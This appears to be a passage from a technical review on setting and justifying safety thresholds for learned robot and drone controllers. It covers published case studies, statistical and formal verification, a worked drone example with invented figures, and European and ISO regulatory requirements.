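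Cleaveland and colleagues trained six neural networks to steer a small car through a corridor using 21 distance readings. With the sensor model from training, all six had positive margins at the 90% level. All six margins became negative when the researchers removed five readings at random, and also when they used a sensor model learned from real data. The controller with the largest margin in training conditions, 0.09 m, had the worst result with the learned sensor model, so a limit on the training margin would have favoured the wrong controller. In a second study, with an underwater vehicle, the ranking from a simple simulation held in a more detailed one.

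The paper also offers a way to transfer a result from one system to another. If the trajectories of the two systems never differ by more than Δ, the margin shrinks by at most Δ. For the car, however, the largest observed difference between trajectories under the two altered sensor models exceeded 2.5 m for every controller. The most reliable of the six controllers overstepped its limit by an average of 0.10 m in its worst 10% of runs with the learned sensor model, but the transferred bound was 2.89 m. Using the distribution of the differences reduced the bound to 1.63 m, which is still far too loose to set a useful limit in a corridor.

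### Formal verification

Formal verification proves a claim about every state in a region instead of testing a sample of them. One approach calculates a set that contains every state the system can reach in the next step, then repeats the calculation from that set. If none of the sets touches a pier, no starting state in the region leads to a collision within the steps calculated. The calculated sets are larger than the true ones, and the excess can build up until the method can no longer prove that a safe controller is safe.

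*Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) applies this approach to a drone with a linear motion model and a network with two hidden layers of 32 units. This network has about 1,400 parameters. The network that flies the Crazyflie has about 5,600, and OpenVLA, one of the robot arm policies in the LIBERO tests, has about 7 billion.

Another approach looks for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls as the system settles, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. If the function falls at every step from every state in a region where it is below some value, the system stays in that region and settles. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark of this kind for a drone that moves in two dimensions. It replaces the usual equations with a small neural network trained to approximate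 the drone's physics, because this makes the proof easier. The result holds for a real drone only if the approximation error is small enough not to matter.

According to ISO/IEC, formal methods can provide guarantees but may be unable to check every property, while statistical methods explore more widely and can find counterexamples but can't guarantee that no others exist. A proof for the inspection drone might cover every gust up to 14 m/s and every position error up to 0.3 m. The operator would still need wind records to estimate how often stronger gusts occur, and real flights to check that the drone moves as the model predicts.

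## Case reports: published attempts to set and apply limits

Few researchers have published a complete attempt, in which they set limits for a learned controller, test it and report a decision. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* contains one of the fullest examples. In it, Calum Imrie and colleagues at the University of York use a simulated delivery vehicle to demonstrate AMLAS-RL, their adaptation of the AMLAS guidance to reinforcement learning.

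### Three requirements for a delivery vehicle

The vehicle must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. It should also spend little time in unsafe zones, which represent anything that could damage its cargo, such as radiation. The simulator places everything at random before each mission. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per time step. Its neural network takes in 48 range readings and sets the speeds of two wheels.

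Imrie and colleagues set three requirements before training:

- The vehicle reaches the goal before its energy runs out, with a probability of at least 60%.
- It spends no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.
- It hits the obstacle with a probability of at most 10%.

Imrie and colleagues attribute the 60% to "domain knowledge" but don't say what that knowledge was. The 20 steps came from a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team asks how a system might deviate from its intended behaviour and what would follow. The study found that about 20 steps in total could put the cargo at substantial risk. The collision limit is also based on a hazard, because people who retrieve a damaged vehicle may get hurt. But they don't explain why the limit is 10% and not 1%.

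They could have derived the limit from an acceptable injury rate. Suppose that each collision requires a retrieval, that one retrieval in 1,000 injures someone, and that the company accepts one injury per 10,000 missions (both rates are invented). Then at most 10% of missions may end in a collision. If the company accepted only one injury per 100,000 missions, the limit would be 1%.

AMLAS and AMLAS-RL both leave this kind of derivation to the wider safety process and assume that the requirements they receive are correct. AMLAS-RL's contribution is to protect the limits from later adjustment. The developers must finalize the requirements before they build the controller, and a separate team writes a verification plan that the developers cannot see.

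The published requirements also contain mistakes. As written, the collision requirement sets the probability of avoiding the obstacle at 0.1. The formulas for an automated check swap the codes for a collision and an arrival, so a program that followed them exactly would require the vehicle to crash in at least 60% of missions. The results make the intended meaning clear, but an engineer who copied the formulas could approve the wrong controller.

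### Recalculating the decision

The developers tested the controller in 1,000 random trials. The verification team then ran 500 random trials and another 250 in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 m from the obstacle. The team also used 5,000 trials to estimate how the vehicle moves between simplified states, and a model-checking program calculated the probability of each outcome from these estimates.

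| Test | Reached the goal | Average time in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, 1,000 trials | 60.2% | 15.94 steps | 7.56% |
| Verification, 500 random trials | 60.8% | 15.51 steps | 5.4% |
| Verification, 250 trials near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.48 steps | 7.6% |
| Model checking | 60.4% | 17.52 steps | 5.8% |

The developers concluded that the controller met the requirements and handed it over. The random verification trials and the model check seemed to confirm their conclusion, but near the obstacle the vehicle failed to meet the limits for success and for time in unsafe zones. Imrie and colleagues therefore advised re-examining the plans for training and testing.

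The developers did not show that the vehicle succeeds at least 60% of the time. It succeeded in 602 of 1,000 trials, which gives a 95% lower binomial confidence bound of about 57.6%. They would have needed 626 successes to support the 60% claim. A longer test would hardly have helped, because if the true success rate were 60.2%, they would need more than 160,000 trials for an even chance of showing that it exceeds 60%. Even if the model-checking result were a direct count of 5,000 trials, its lower bound would be about 59%.

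The trials near the obstacle did not show that the success rate was below 60% either. The vehicle succeeded in 144 of these 250 trials (57.6%, by coincidence the same figure as the bound above). A vehicle with a true rate of exactly 60% would do that badly or worse in about 24% of 250-trial tests, and the result is compatible with a true rate as high as 63%. It is also unclear whether the 60% requirement applies to each kind of start or to all missions together. If it applies to all missions together, a lower rate near the obstacle would not violate it, because the random trials already include some starts there.

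The limit of 20 steps applies to every mission, but both teams compared it with an average. An average of 15.94 steps could mean that no missions exceeded the limit or that about three-quarters of them did. For example, if four missions in five spent 5 steps in unsafe zones and the fifth spent 60, the average would be 16, and one delivery in five would put the cargo at risk. To check the requirement, the teams needed the share of missions over 20 steps. They also needed a limit on that share, because no finite test can show that a mission will never exceed 20 steps.

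An average above the limit is more informative. If the average near the obstacle was 23.48 steps, at least one mission must have taken more than 20, which breaks the requirement as written. Imrie and colleagues were therefore right to send the controller back, although its success rate did not justify doing so.

The collision limit is the only one that the random trials support with 95% confidence. The upper bound on the collision rate is about 9% in the developers' test and 7% in the verification team's, both below the permitted 10%. (The 7.56% figure cannot be exact, since it would mean 75.6 collisions in 1,000 trials.) Near the obstacle, the bound is about 11%, so the vehicle could exceed the limit there.

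In the developers' test, about 32% of missions ended with neither an arrival nor a collision, so the vehicle must have run out of energy. But in successful missions it had an average of 161 of its 250 energy units left. The policy may therefore be getting stuck in some layouts, and a larger battery would probably not help much.

According to Hawkins and colleagues, a failed verification can lead developers to revisit the data, the training or the requirements themselves. Requirements are sometimes wrong, but a score of 57.6% is no reason to lower the limit from 60% to 55%. A company should change a limit only for a reason that would have been just as good before the test, and should then retest the controller with new trials.

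### Five limits for robot grasping

Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, describes a simulated acceptance test for robot arms that pick up objects and put them down. A policy passes only if it meets all five limits:

| Metric | Limit | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Successful grasps | at least 92% | absolute |
| Dropped objects | at most 3% | absolute |
| Collisions | none | absolute |
| Average time per attempt | at most 1.1 times the baseline | relative |
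| Missed grasps | at most 1.2 times the baseline | relative |

Kim writes that the thresholds are "derived from industrial safety standards". The paper cites two such standards for robots but says that they give limited guidance on learned policies. Kim shows no calculation that derives 92% or 3% from either standard. The ban on collisions follows from treating every collision as a safety violation. Kim gives no source for the multipliers of 1.1 and 1.2.

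A relative limit depends on how good the baseline is. Kim's baseline, a scripted controller, succeeded in all 68 test scenarios and so missed no grasps. A limit of 1.2 times its miss rate is therefore zero, and a single missed grasp is enough to reject a learned policy. In a separate experiment with a much wider range of objects and conditions, a scripted controller missed the object in about 10% of attempts with one type of arm, so the same limit would allow misses in about 12%. That controller succeeded only 33.3% of the time, so it would have failed the 92% limit itself.

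Like the FDA's two absolute rules for glucose sensors, the ban on collisions is harder to meet in a longer test. If the scenarios were independent draws, a policy that collides in 1% of attempts would have about an even chance of completing 68 attempts without a collision, but almost no chance of completing 1,000. Zero collisions in 68 attempts is consistent with a true collision rate of up to 4.3% at 95% confidence. Kim would have to state the number of trials to make the ban a limit on risk.

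The success limit also depends on the mix of scenarios. Only ten of the 68 are adversarial, with poor light, clutter, slippery surfaces or moving disturbances. A policy could fail half of these and still reach a success rate of 92.6% by succeeding in all the others. That would meet the success limit, though the policy might still break one of the other limits.

Kim tested seven learned policies, and none succeeded in any scenario. One had succeeded in 97.65% of LIBERO tasks in a different simulator. Kim attributes the difference to the simulators' graphics, physics and objects, and rules out a fault in the test setup because the scripted controller succeeded in every scenario. But a scripted controller probably doesn't use the camera images, so its success isn't evidence that the learned policies received usable images. Rejecting all seven for use in this setup was reasonable whatever caused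 the failures.

Kim also combines several measures into a score from 0 to 100. The policy that had done so well on LIBERO scored 49 without a single successful grasp, although the published formula would give such a policy at most 45. It earned points for being fast and avoiding collisions, which is easy to do without picking anything up. The pass rule avoids this problem because a policy cannot make up for a missed limit with points elsewhere.

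Kim's operating advice is less strict than the acceptance test. Kim recommends handling only objects with a friction coefficient above 0.49, the value at which the scripted controller's success rate crosses 50%. Even above 0.8, the controller succeeded only a little more than 70% of the time. A factory that followed this advice could use the robot in conditions where it would fail the 92% limit. To set a restriction consistent with the test, Kim would have to find the conditions in which the success rate reaches 92%.

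### Whether other thresholds would change the decisions

If nobody can derive a threshold, a researcher can at least use a sensitivity analysis to check how much depends on it. This means repeating the decisions with other thresholds and recording which decisions change.

Kong and Fresca (2026), in *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies*, set and applied limits for controllers of fluid flows, such as one that reduces drag by rotating a cylinder. They trained the controllers partly with a surrogate, a fast learned approximation, because accurate flow simulations are slow. The training algorithm uses the action gradient, which is how the result would change with a small change in the command. A surrogate can predict the flow well and still get this gradient wrong. One predicted the quantity to be minimised with a correlation of 0.9996, but its action gradients had a correlation of only 0.459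 with those from the accurate simulation.

They therefore accepted a surrogate only if it passed three checks against the accurate simulation. The correlation between the two sets of gradients had to be at least 0.70, and the gradients had to have the same sign in at least 70% of cases. The median of the correlations for each actuator, such as one rotating cylinder, had to be at least 0.50. They fixed these values before each check and set the last one lower because that check used fewer samples.

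In their sensitivity analysis, Kong and Fresca varied the threshold for the overall correlation from 0.50 to 0.90, for signs from 0.50 to 0.89, and for the median from 0.30 to 0.63. No decision changed, whether they varied the thresholds separately or all together. They say that these intervals "do not derive the thresholds", and that no theory links the thresholds to how well a trained controller performs.

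The intervals are wide because few surrogates came close to the thresholds. For example, one rejected surrogate had a median correlation of −0.34 and one accepted surrogate had 0.89, so any threshold between those values separates them. *ROBOGATE* is an extreme case because its success rates were 0% and 100%, so every success limit above zero leads to the same decisions. A stable decision therefore shows that the exact threshold did not matter for the systems already tested, but it might matter for a new surrogate with a median correlation of, for example, 0.45.

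The choice of metric mattered more than the size of the threshold, as the choice of success criterion did in the J-turn study. Kong and Fresca would have accepted the surrogate with a median correlation of −0.34 if they had instead required at least 0.70 on a measure of the angle between the two gradients. They rejected this measure because it mostly reflects the part of the gradient that is the same in every state, so it can miss errors in how the gradient changes between states.

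Passing the checks did not guarantee a good controller either. One surrogate's gradients had a correlation of 0.996 with the accurate ones, but a controller trained through it without further safeguards made the flow 0.52% worse than no control. Researchers could derive the thresholds by training controllers through many surrogates of different quality and finding the correlation below which the controllers stop meeting their own requirement. Aircraft engineers derived damping ratios from pilot ratings in a similar way.

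The same work also sets a limit on a finished controller, and this decision was much more sensitive to the exact limit. Kong and Fresca compared their controller for a chaotic equation with a standard learned controller, using a non-inferiority margin like the one in the insulin trial. They allowed a cost up to 10% higher than the standard controller's 71.93, a margin of 7.19. Their controller's cost was 2.99 higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.09 to 7.08. It passed, but would have failed with a margin of 9.8%. They fixed the 10% before the comparison but don't explain why a 10% higher cost is acceptable.

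The bridge operator could run the same analysis on the invented gust tests. With a failure limit of 1.05%, the drone's break point was 15 m/s. Any limit from about 0.8% to just under 2.8% would have given the same break point, because failures rise steeply between 15 and 16 m/s, so the operator doesn't need to know the pilots' failure rate very precisely. But if the limit fell to 0.5%, the drone would no longer pass at 15 m/s, and the operator would have to restrict flights further or find a better controller.

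### Alarm levels from undisturbed runs

An operator may want an alarm that warns when an accepted controller is behaving abnormally. *Breaking the Epistemic Trap* (Banerjee and Goan, 2026) sets two alarm levels for a simulated two-legged walking robot. Banerjee and Goan were concerned about combined disturbances. In one severe case, losing sensor information reduced performance by 19% and a change in the robot's physics reduced it by 27%, but both together reduced it by 77%.

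The combined loss exceeded the sum of the separate losses by more than 5% of normal performance in only about 13% of 120 configurations. If the threshold were zero instead of 5%, the share would be about 25%.

The alarm's score has two parts. One measures how much the robot's movements differ from the predictions of five small neural networks trained on normal walking. The other is a penalty for hidden sensors and delayed commands. In one series of runs, the average score was 0.036 without disturbances, 0.089 with hidden sensors, 0.332 with delayed commands and 0.496 with both.

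Banerjee and Goan set the lower alarm level at 0.2, slightly above the score's 95th percentile in undisturbed runs (about 0.15), to avoid false alarms. They set the upper level at 0.5, which they describe as the gap between the average scores for delayed commands and for both disturbances together, but 0.5 is above both averages. They checked this upper level on the same combined disturbance they had used to choose it, and the score rose as high as 1.376 before the robot fell. That is encouraging, but measuring how often the alarm would miss a fall or go off without one would require new runs.

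The penalty also makes the alarm look better than it may be. The formula uses the actual length of the delay, which a real robot would first have to detect. A delay of one time step adds 0.3 to the score. That alone exceeds the lower alarm level, so the alarm would go off even if the robot walked normally.

Setting a threshold at a percentile of undisturbed runs is a good way to control false alarms. *ROBOGATE*'s monitoring rule has no such basis. It gives a warning when the success rate over the last 100 attempts drops by 5%. If the 5% means five percentage points, a robot whose true success rate stayed at 92% would be at or below the warning level about 6% of the time by chance. Kim could have found this out by running the monitor on a robot that was working normally.

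However, a percentile shows only what is unusual for a controller, which may differ from what is dangerous. Suppose the pilot can no longer prevent a collision once the inspection drone drifts more than 0.5 m (all figures here are invented). If the drone's largest drift stays below 0.20 m in 95% of calm missions, the operator might set the alarm at 0.25 m. With a worse controller, the 95th percentile might be 0.55 m and the alarm level 0.60 m, so the alarm would sound only after the drone had passed the limit. The operator can use the percentile to choose an alarm level below 0.5 m, but not to change the limit. If a controller's normal drift leaves no room for an alarm below the limit, the operator should reject the controller.

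### Hazards, baselines and unexplained numbers

The four studies contain limits with very different support:

| Study | Limit | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|
| Imrie and colleagues | 20 steps in unsafe zones | hazard: damage to the cargo |
| Imrie and colleagues | 10% collisions | none given, although they name a hazard |
| Imrie and colleagues | 60% success | unspecified domain knowledge |
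| Kim | no collisions | hazard: every collision counts as a safety violation |
| Kim | 92% success, 3% drops | standards, but no derivation |
| Kim | 1.1 times the time, 1.2 times the misses | baseline with unexplained multipliers |
| Kong and Fresca | 0.70, 0.70 and 0.50 for surrogates | none, but decisions were stable |
| Kong and Fresca | 10% higher cost | baseline with an unexplained margin |
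| Banerjee and Goan | lower alarm level of 0.2 | percentile of undisturbed runs, plus a margin |
| Banerjee and Goan | upper alarm level of 0.5 | disturbed runs of the same robot |

The 20-step limit is the only one above zero that anyone traced to a hazard, but both teams tested it with the wrong statistic. The 10% collision limit has much better test results, but nobody explained why it was set at 10%. Meeting either limit is therefore not enough to accept a controller, which needs to pass a careful test of a well-founded limit.

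A baseline gives readers a starting point they can check, but someone still has to decide how much worse than the baseline a controller may be. Kim and Kong and Fresca chose round numbers for this margin. None of the four studies starts from a safety target for the whole system and divides it among the components, as Dong and colleagues did for their underwater robot.

### What published examples cannot show about industry

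These studies are not evidence that companies generally choose their limits arbitrarily. Imrie and colleagues invented their vehicle to demonstrate a method, so no customer would have to accept a delivery service that fails in four missions out of ten. Kong and Fresca wanted to train flow controllers with fewer computationally intensive simulations, and Banerjee and Goan wanted to argue for a new kind of safety monitoring. Only Kim works for a company, and all four studies took place in simulation.

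These studies are not a random sample of companies, so they do not show how many companies in industry derive all their limits. Even if four companies had been chosen at random and none had derived all its limits, up to 53% of all companies could still have done so, at 95% confidence.

Some fuller safety cases are public. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents one for the learned component of a system that brakes for pedestrians. It follows AMLAS, which calls for 34 pieces of evidence. Another safety case covers a learned component on the Quanser QCar, a small physical test car, but its makers applied only three stages of AMLAS, and did so after the component existed. Imrie and colleagues mention that work as a response to the lack of accessible safety cases for autonomous systems with learned components.

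Companies have reason to keep their safety cases private, because these documents can reveal how a product works and where it fails. The unpublished safety cases may derive their limits better than these studies do, or not at all. Regulators and independent assessors who read them could publish how many of the limits come with a derivation, without naming the companies.

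## Combining the evidence into one justified limit

No single kind of evidence supports a complete threshold, so the operator of the inspection drone has to combine evidence from several sources, which may conflict.

### What each kind of evidence settles

For the drone, whose figures are all invented, the evidence divides roughly like this:

| Evidence | What it mainly settles | Result for the drone |
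|---|---|---|
| Records of past operation | how often failure is tolerable | at most 1 failure per 1,000 missions overall, and 1.05% in unfamiliar conditions |
| Expert judgement | what counts as failure, and how much margin people want | a drift of more than 0.5 m or a collision; 20% above the expected gust |
| Stress tests | the conditions in which the limit holds | gusts of up to 15 m/s |
| Statistical theory | how sure the operator can be | 95%, after 284 missions without a failure |

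The kinds of evidence overlap. The expected gust of 14 m/s comes from wind records, but the operator uses it to judge a stress test. The drift speed behind the 0.5 m limit could come from pilots' estimates or from flight logs, and the operator should check one against the other. If the pilots estimated 0.6 m/s and the logs showed 0.9 m/s, the same calculation would allow only 0.2 m of drift.

In that case the operator should use the logs, because drift speed is a matter of fact. A pilot's preference for a 20% margin, however, is not mistaken just because the controller lacks that margin, and pilots' confidence in the controller cannot raise its break point. When a preference conflicts with a test result, the operator has to change the controller, change how it is used, or persuade people to accept something else.

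Cost can also clash with the limit, but an expensive test is no reason to accept more failures.

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, explains that a measured failure rate is rarely enough by itself because nobody knows exactly how often dangerous situations occur in real operation, so the measured rate only approximates the real one. He combines the measured rate with evidence about weaknesses in the trained model and about how well other safeguards catch its errors. For the drone, this evidence could come from a search for sequences of gusts that cause a crash and a test of whether the pilot takes over in time. Burton developed his approach for supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, but he expects it can be adapted to reinforcement learning.

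### The drone's missing margin

The pilots want the drone to withstand gusts of 16.8 m/s, 20% stronger than the expected 14 m/s. Its break point is 15 m/s, a margin of only 7%. The operator can have the controller retrained, restrict flights or argue for a smaller margin.

The controller failed in 2.4% of missions at 16 m/s and 11% at 17 m/s, so its failure rate at 16.8 m/s is probably around 9%. Retraining would have to cut that rate almost ninefold to meet the limit. More training might help if the controller was trained on few strong gusts, but if the motors are already at full thrust, the drone needs better motors. After retraining, the operator would also have to repeat the other tests, because a controller trained for strong gusts may fly worse in calm air. To pass a simulated test of 5,000 missions at 16.8 m/s, the new controller could fail at most 40 times.

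Restricting flights is quicker. The operator could forbid flights whenever the forecast includes gusts above 12.5 m/s, since 15 m/s is 20% above that speed. Burton expects that many learned systems will need such restrictions before anyone can make a convincing case for their safety. If such forecasts occurred on 6% of 250 working days a year, the operator would lose 15 working days.

However, the pilots wanted a margin above a gust that only one mission in 1,000 exceeds, and gusts may exceed the forecast much more often than that. The operator therefore has to compare past forecasts with the gusts that followed. Suppose that when the forecast was 12.5 m/s or less, the 99.9th percentile of the strongest gust per mission was 13.5 m/s. The margin would be only 11%, so the operator would have to lower the forecast above which it forbids flights.

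It should also check how often gusts above 15 m/s arrive without warning. If it found none in 4,000 independent missions with acceptable forecasts, such gusts could still occur in up to 0.075% of missions, at 95% confidence. If the drone crashed every time one occurred, those crashes could use up three-quarters of the failures that the target allows.

To argue for a smaller margin, the operator first has to ask the pilots what the 20% is for. Suppose they allowed 10% for gusts that speed up between the piers and 10% for simulator errors, which compound to 21%. The operator can measure both. If sensors on the piers recorded gusts at most 3% stronger than those at the weather station, and real flights showed a simulator error of at most 4%, the drone would need to withstand 14 × 1.03 × 1.04 = 15.0 m/s. The controller would just pass, with no margin left for unlisted causes such as worn propellers.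 If part of the 20% is caution, measurements can't justify removing it, and the operator needs the agreement of the people who asked for it.

The operator should restrict flights now and ask the maker to retrain the controller. Any controller flown without the restriction must still reach 16.8 m/s. Arguing for a smaller margin is the least convincing choice, because the operator would be looking for reasons only after learning that the drone had failed to meet the larger one.

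### How the limit depends on its inputs

The restriction on windy days does not change the limit for unfamiliar conditions, which is 1.05% if they make up 5% of missions. Suppose the operator turns down some work at unfamiliar bridges and flies more routine missions instead, so that the share falls to 3%. The allocation formula then gives

(0.1% − 0.97 × 0.05%) ÷ 0.03 ≈ 1.7%.

The overall target stays the same, but each flight at an unfamiliar bridge may now be riskier for the people below. The operator also has to keep the share to 3%. If it rose back to 5%, a controller that only just met the new limit would fail in 0.13% of all missions, a third more than the target allows. The looser limit would not solve the gust problem either, because the controller's 2.4% failure rate at 16 m/s is still too high.

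A sensitivity analysis shows which inputs deserve the most attention:

| Change to one input | Limit in unfamiliar conditions | Missions needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.05% | 284 |
| Unfamiliar conditions in 3% of missions, not 5% | 1.7% | 174 |
| Unfamiliar conditions in 10% of missions, not 5% | 0.55% | 544 |
| Failure rate in nominal conditions of 0.08%, not 0.05% | 0.48% | 623 |
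| Drone leaves its operating domain in 0.02% of missions and always fails there | 0.65% | 460 |
| Overall target of 0.05%, not 0.1% | 0.05% | 5,990 |

The target has the largest effect on the limit. Failures in nominal conditions already use up almost half of the target, so halving it leaves almost nothing for unfamiliar conditions. The drone would then have to fly as reliably at unfamiliar bridges as at familiar ones. This is a problem because the pilots' short record makes the target very uncertain. A longer record of human flights would improve the limit more than a better estimate of the wind would.

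The assumption that the drone always fails outside its operating domain comes from *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022). The paper makes this assumption because nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the domain. In its example, a component that looks for stop signs on German roads may miss a sign with a probability of at most 0.002, at 99.99% confidence. To meet this limit in a test with 100,000 images of stop signs, it must miss fewer than 149. If 0.05% of the images in use come from outside the domain, perhaps because the car has crossed into France, the test limit falls by a quarter, to about 0.0015, and the component may miss only about 105 signs.

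### Two criteria for acceptable risk

Kläs and colleagues recommend building a safety case on two complementary criteria, a numerical target (such as a maximum failure rate) and the British principle that the remaining risk must be as low as reasonably practicable. Each criterion gets its own argument because a system can meet either one and still be unacceptable.

A drone that meets the numerical target would not satisfy the second criterion if flying more slowly near the piers could easily prevent half of its remaining failures. A drone that still fails in 3% of missions in unfamiliar conditions after its maker has tried every affordable improvement would satisfy the second criterion, but the operator should reject it.

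The second criterion matters most where the target is easy to meet. Kläs and colleagues describe a warning that helps people avoid mistakes in a situation where the risk was already accepted without one. Even an unreliable warning would be an improvement, so the target could be lenient. Without the second criterion, the developers could stop once they met that target, even if a little more work might make the warning much better.

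The two arguments also need different evidence. According to Kläs and colleagues, work done while building and analysing a model can remove faults, but it cannot show how often the remaining ones will cause failures. For that, developers need a clear specification, tests and data from operation. To support the second argument, the drone's maker should keep a log of the improvements it tried, the time and money each one took, and how many failures it prevented. If three more weeks of training prevented only one failure in 10,000 missions, that would be a reason to stop training and look for improvements elsewhere.

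### The objection of false precision

A critic could say that a limit of 1.05% looks like a measurement but is a guess. The pilots' record is short, the 5% share of unfamiliar conditions is a forecast, and the simulated bridges may not resemble real ones. A precise figure could also distract from dangers that nobody has quantified.

Kläs and colleagues argue that developers can estimate how often inputs that trigger a fault will occur. They are replying to an older objection that a program does not fail at random as a worn part does, because in the same state it always gives the same output for the same input. They consider such estimates particularly reasonable for learned components, because some faults almost certainly remain and good methods exist for estimating their effects.

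The critic is right about the decimals. The operator could round the limit to 1%, which would require 299 missions without a failure, only 15 more than before. It should also publish the range of limits that its uncertain inputs could produce.

But leaving out the number would not remove the uncertainty, because the operator would still be accepting some unknown failure rate. With a written calculation, someone who doubts the 5% can enter another figure and see how the limit changes, which is impossible with a phrase like "sufficiently robust". The objection is much stronger for rates such as 10⁻⁹ per hour, which no test can confirm. For a limit of about 1%, it is a reason to show the uncertainty and to use the second criterion as well.

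### Fixing the limit and recording the reasons

An operator who chooses a limit after seeing the results can make almost any controller pass. Suppose the strongest gust exceeds 14 m/s in one mission in 1,000 and 12.5 m/s in one in 100. After the stress test, the operator could declare 12.5 m/s the expected gust and claim that the drone has its 20% margin after all. The drone would be no safer, and ten times as many missions would encounter gusts above the expected one.

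The ISO/IEC draft standard on statistical methods requires developers to justify their thresholds in writing. If they set no threshold at the start, they must define one during development, taking the system's baseline performance into account. A maker could use this rule to choose a limit that its controller already meets, so the bridge operator should fix the limits before it receives any results from the maker.

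AMLAS-RL protects limits by having a separate team plan the verification. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), an American report on research and engineering needs, also recommends a separate team, which should choose its own test data. The report adds that several teams can write requirements independently, and that close agreement between their versions suggests the requirements are valid. If one group of pilots asked for a 20% margin and another for 50%, the operator would have to find out why before testing the drone.

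For the safety case, the operator should record each part of the threshold with its reason and with the changes that would make it invalid. The inspection drone's record might look like this:

| Part | Value | Reason | When to reconsider it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | drift of more than 0.5 m, or a collision | the room a pilot needs to prevent a collision | no pilot watches the flight, or the path is closer to the bridge |
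| Metric | share of missions that fail | matches the pilots' record | missions become much longer |
| Conditions | unfamiliar bridges, with flights only when forecast gusts are at most 12.5 m/s | break point of 15 m/s and a 20% margin | the controller changes, or gusts exceed forecasts too often |
| Limit | 1% failures | pilots' record and the allocation formula | unfamiliar conditions exceed 5% of missions |
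| Confidence | 95%, from 299 missions without a failure | convention | a failure could harm more people |

The confidence level has the weakest justification. The operator could justify it better by weighing the losses from false acceptance against those from false rejection. Recording "convention" as the current justification at least shows readers which part still needs work.

If the operator discovers after a test that its weather station had been reading 10% too low, the operator has to correct the expected gust, whether or not the drone then passes. The safety case should record the old value, the new value, and the date and reason for the change.

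### What the law requires in Europe

Rules for one product and one task sometimes include numerical limits, as the UN's lane-keeping rules do. Broader AI rules generally require developers to choose a suitable limit.

The EU's AI Act requires an appropriate level of robustness but sets no number. *Article 15* (European Commission) also requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, which resembles the criterion of reducing risk as far as practicable. Providers must declare their systems' accuracy and the metrics they used, and the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

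In July 2026, the European Union also postponed Article 15 and the other requirements for high-risk systems, partly because the necessary standards were late. These requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, for example in critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

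The AI Act's robustness requirements do not apply directly to aircraft and machinery, but the rules for those sectors have to incorporate similar ones. Under the changes reproduced in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it adopts aviation rules for AI safety components. It must also add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) lists aviation equipment among the products with the 2028 date, but the inspection drone's maker should look to aviation law for its duties.

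The postponement could discourage improvements. A model of a high-risk system that is on the market before the date the new requirements take effect for that kind of system may remain on sale without meeting them, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. The maker of an insulin controller might hesitate to retrain its network after that date, even if that would make the controller safer.

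The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which is preparing the aviation rules, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and expects them to maintain the current level of safety. That level is relative to the existing record, and the agency's summary gives no failure rate. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers AI that assists people or works together with them, and includes supervised and unsupervised learning. The maker of a self-flying drone whose controller was trained by reinforcement learning would have to check whether the proposal covers the drone.

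Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to each area of aviation. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) presented the first proposal and a proposed third issue of its AI guidance.

### What the technical standards require

ISO 21448 covers road vehicles whose functions are unsafe even though nothing has broken, such as when a camera system fails to recognise a pedestrian. According to Burton, it requires a numerical acceptance criterion for each safety goal, which states how safe the vehicle has to be, and validation targets, which are results that testers can check to show that it is that safe. Manufacturers have to choose and defend the values themselves. For the drone, the criterion could be at most 1 failure per 1,000 missions, and the validation targets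 could be 299 missions at unfamiliar bridges without a failure and a break point of at least 15 m/s.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It gives manufacturers guidance on deriving safety requirements for AI components and arguing that the components meet them, but it does not prescribe a general failure rate.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, focuses on the safety case. The National Academies describe it as a good example of how to document design decisions, risk assessments and tests, with evidence and reasoning for every claim. The standard has no pass mark for performance, so a manufacturer could follow it and still choose a poor limit, although an assessor could see the reasons for that choice.

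In the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks, Part 2 covers formal methods and the December 2025 draft of Part 3 covers statistical methods. The draft tells developers to base thresholds on the task, the conditions of use, existing knowledge and good practice, but it doesn't suggest a value. It requires them to test meaningful combinations of perturbations as well as single ones, which would have exposed the combined failures in the LIBERO-Plus benchmark. It also recommends checking a network again when it moves to different hardware, because less precise arithmetic can change its outputs.

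The draft recommends using two kinds of measurement only to compare networks, not to decide whether one is robust enough. One estimates the smallest input change that alters a network's decision, and the other measures how curved the network's output space is. The draft also warns that statistical tests can miss the long sequences of controller actions that lead to danger. A drone maker that followed the draft would still need stress tests of complete missions.

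### Questions that reveal missing evidence

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) proposes SAFE-RL, a list of 17 questions for developers about readiness for real conditions, risk management and human control. Developers must support every answer with evidence. The researchers prefer questions to ready-made claims because a team that sets out to confirm a claim may overlook evidence against it.

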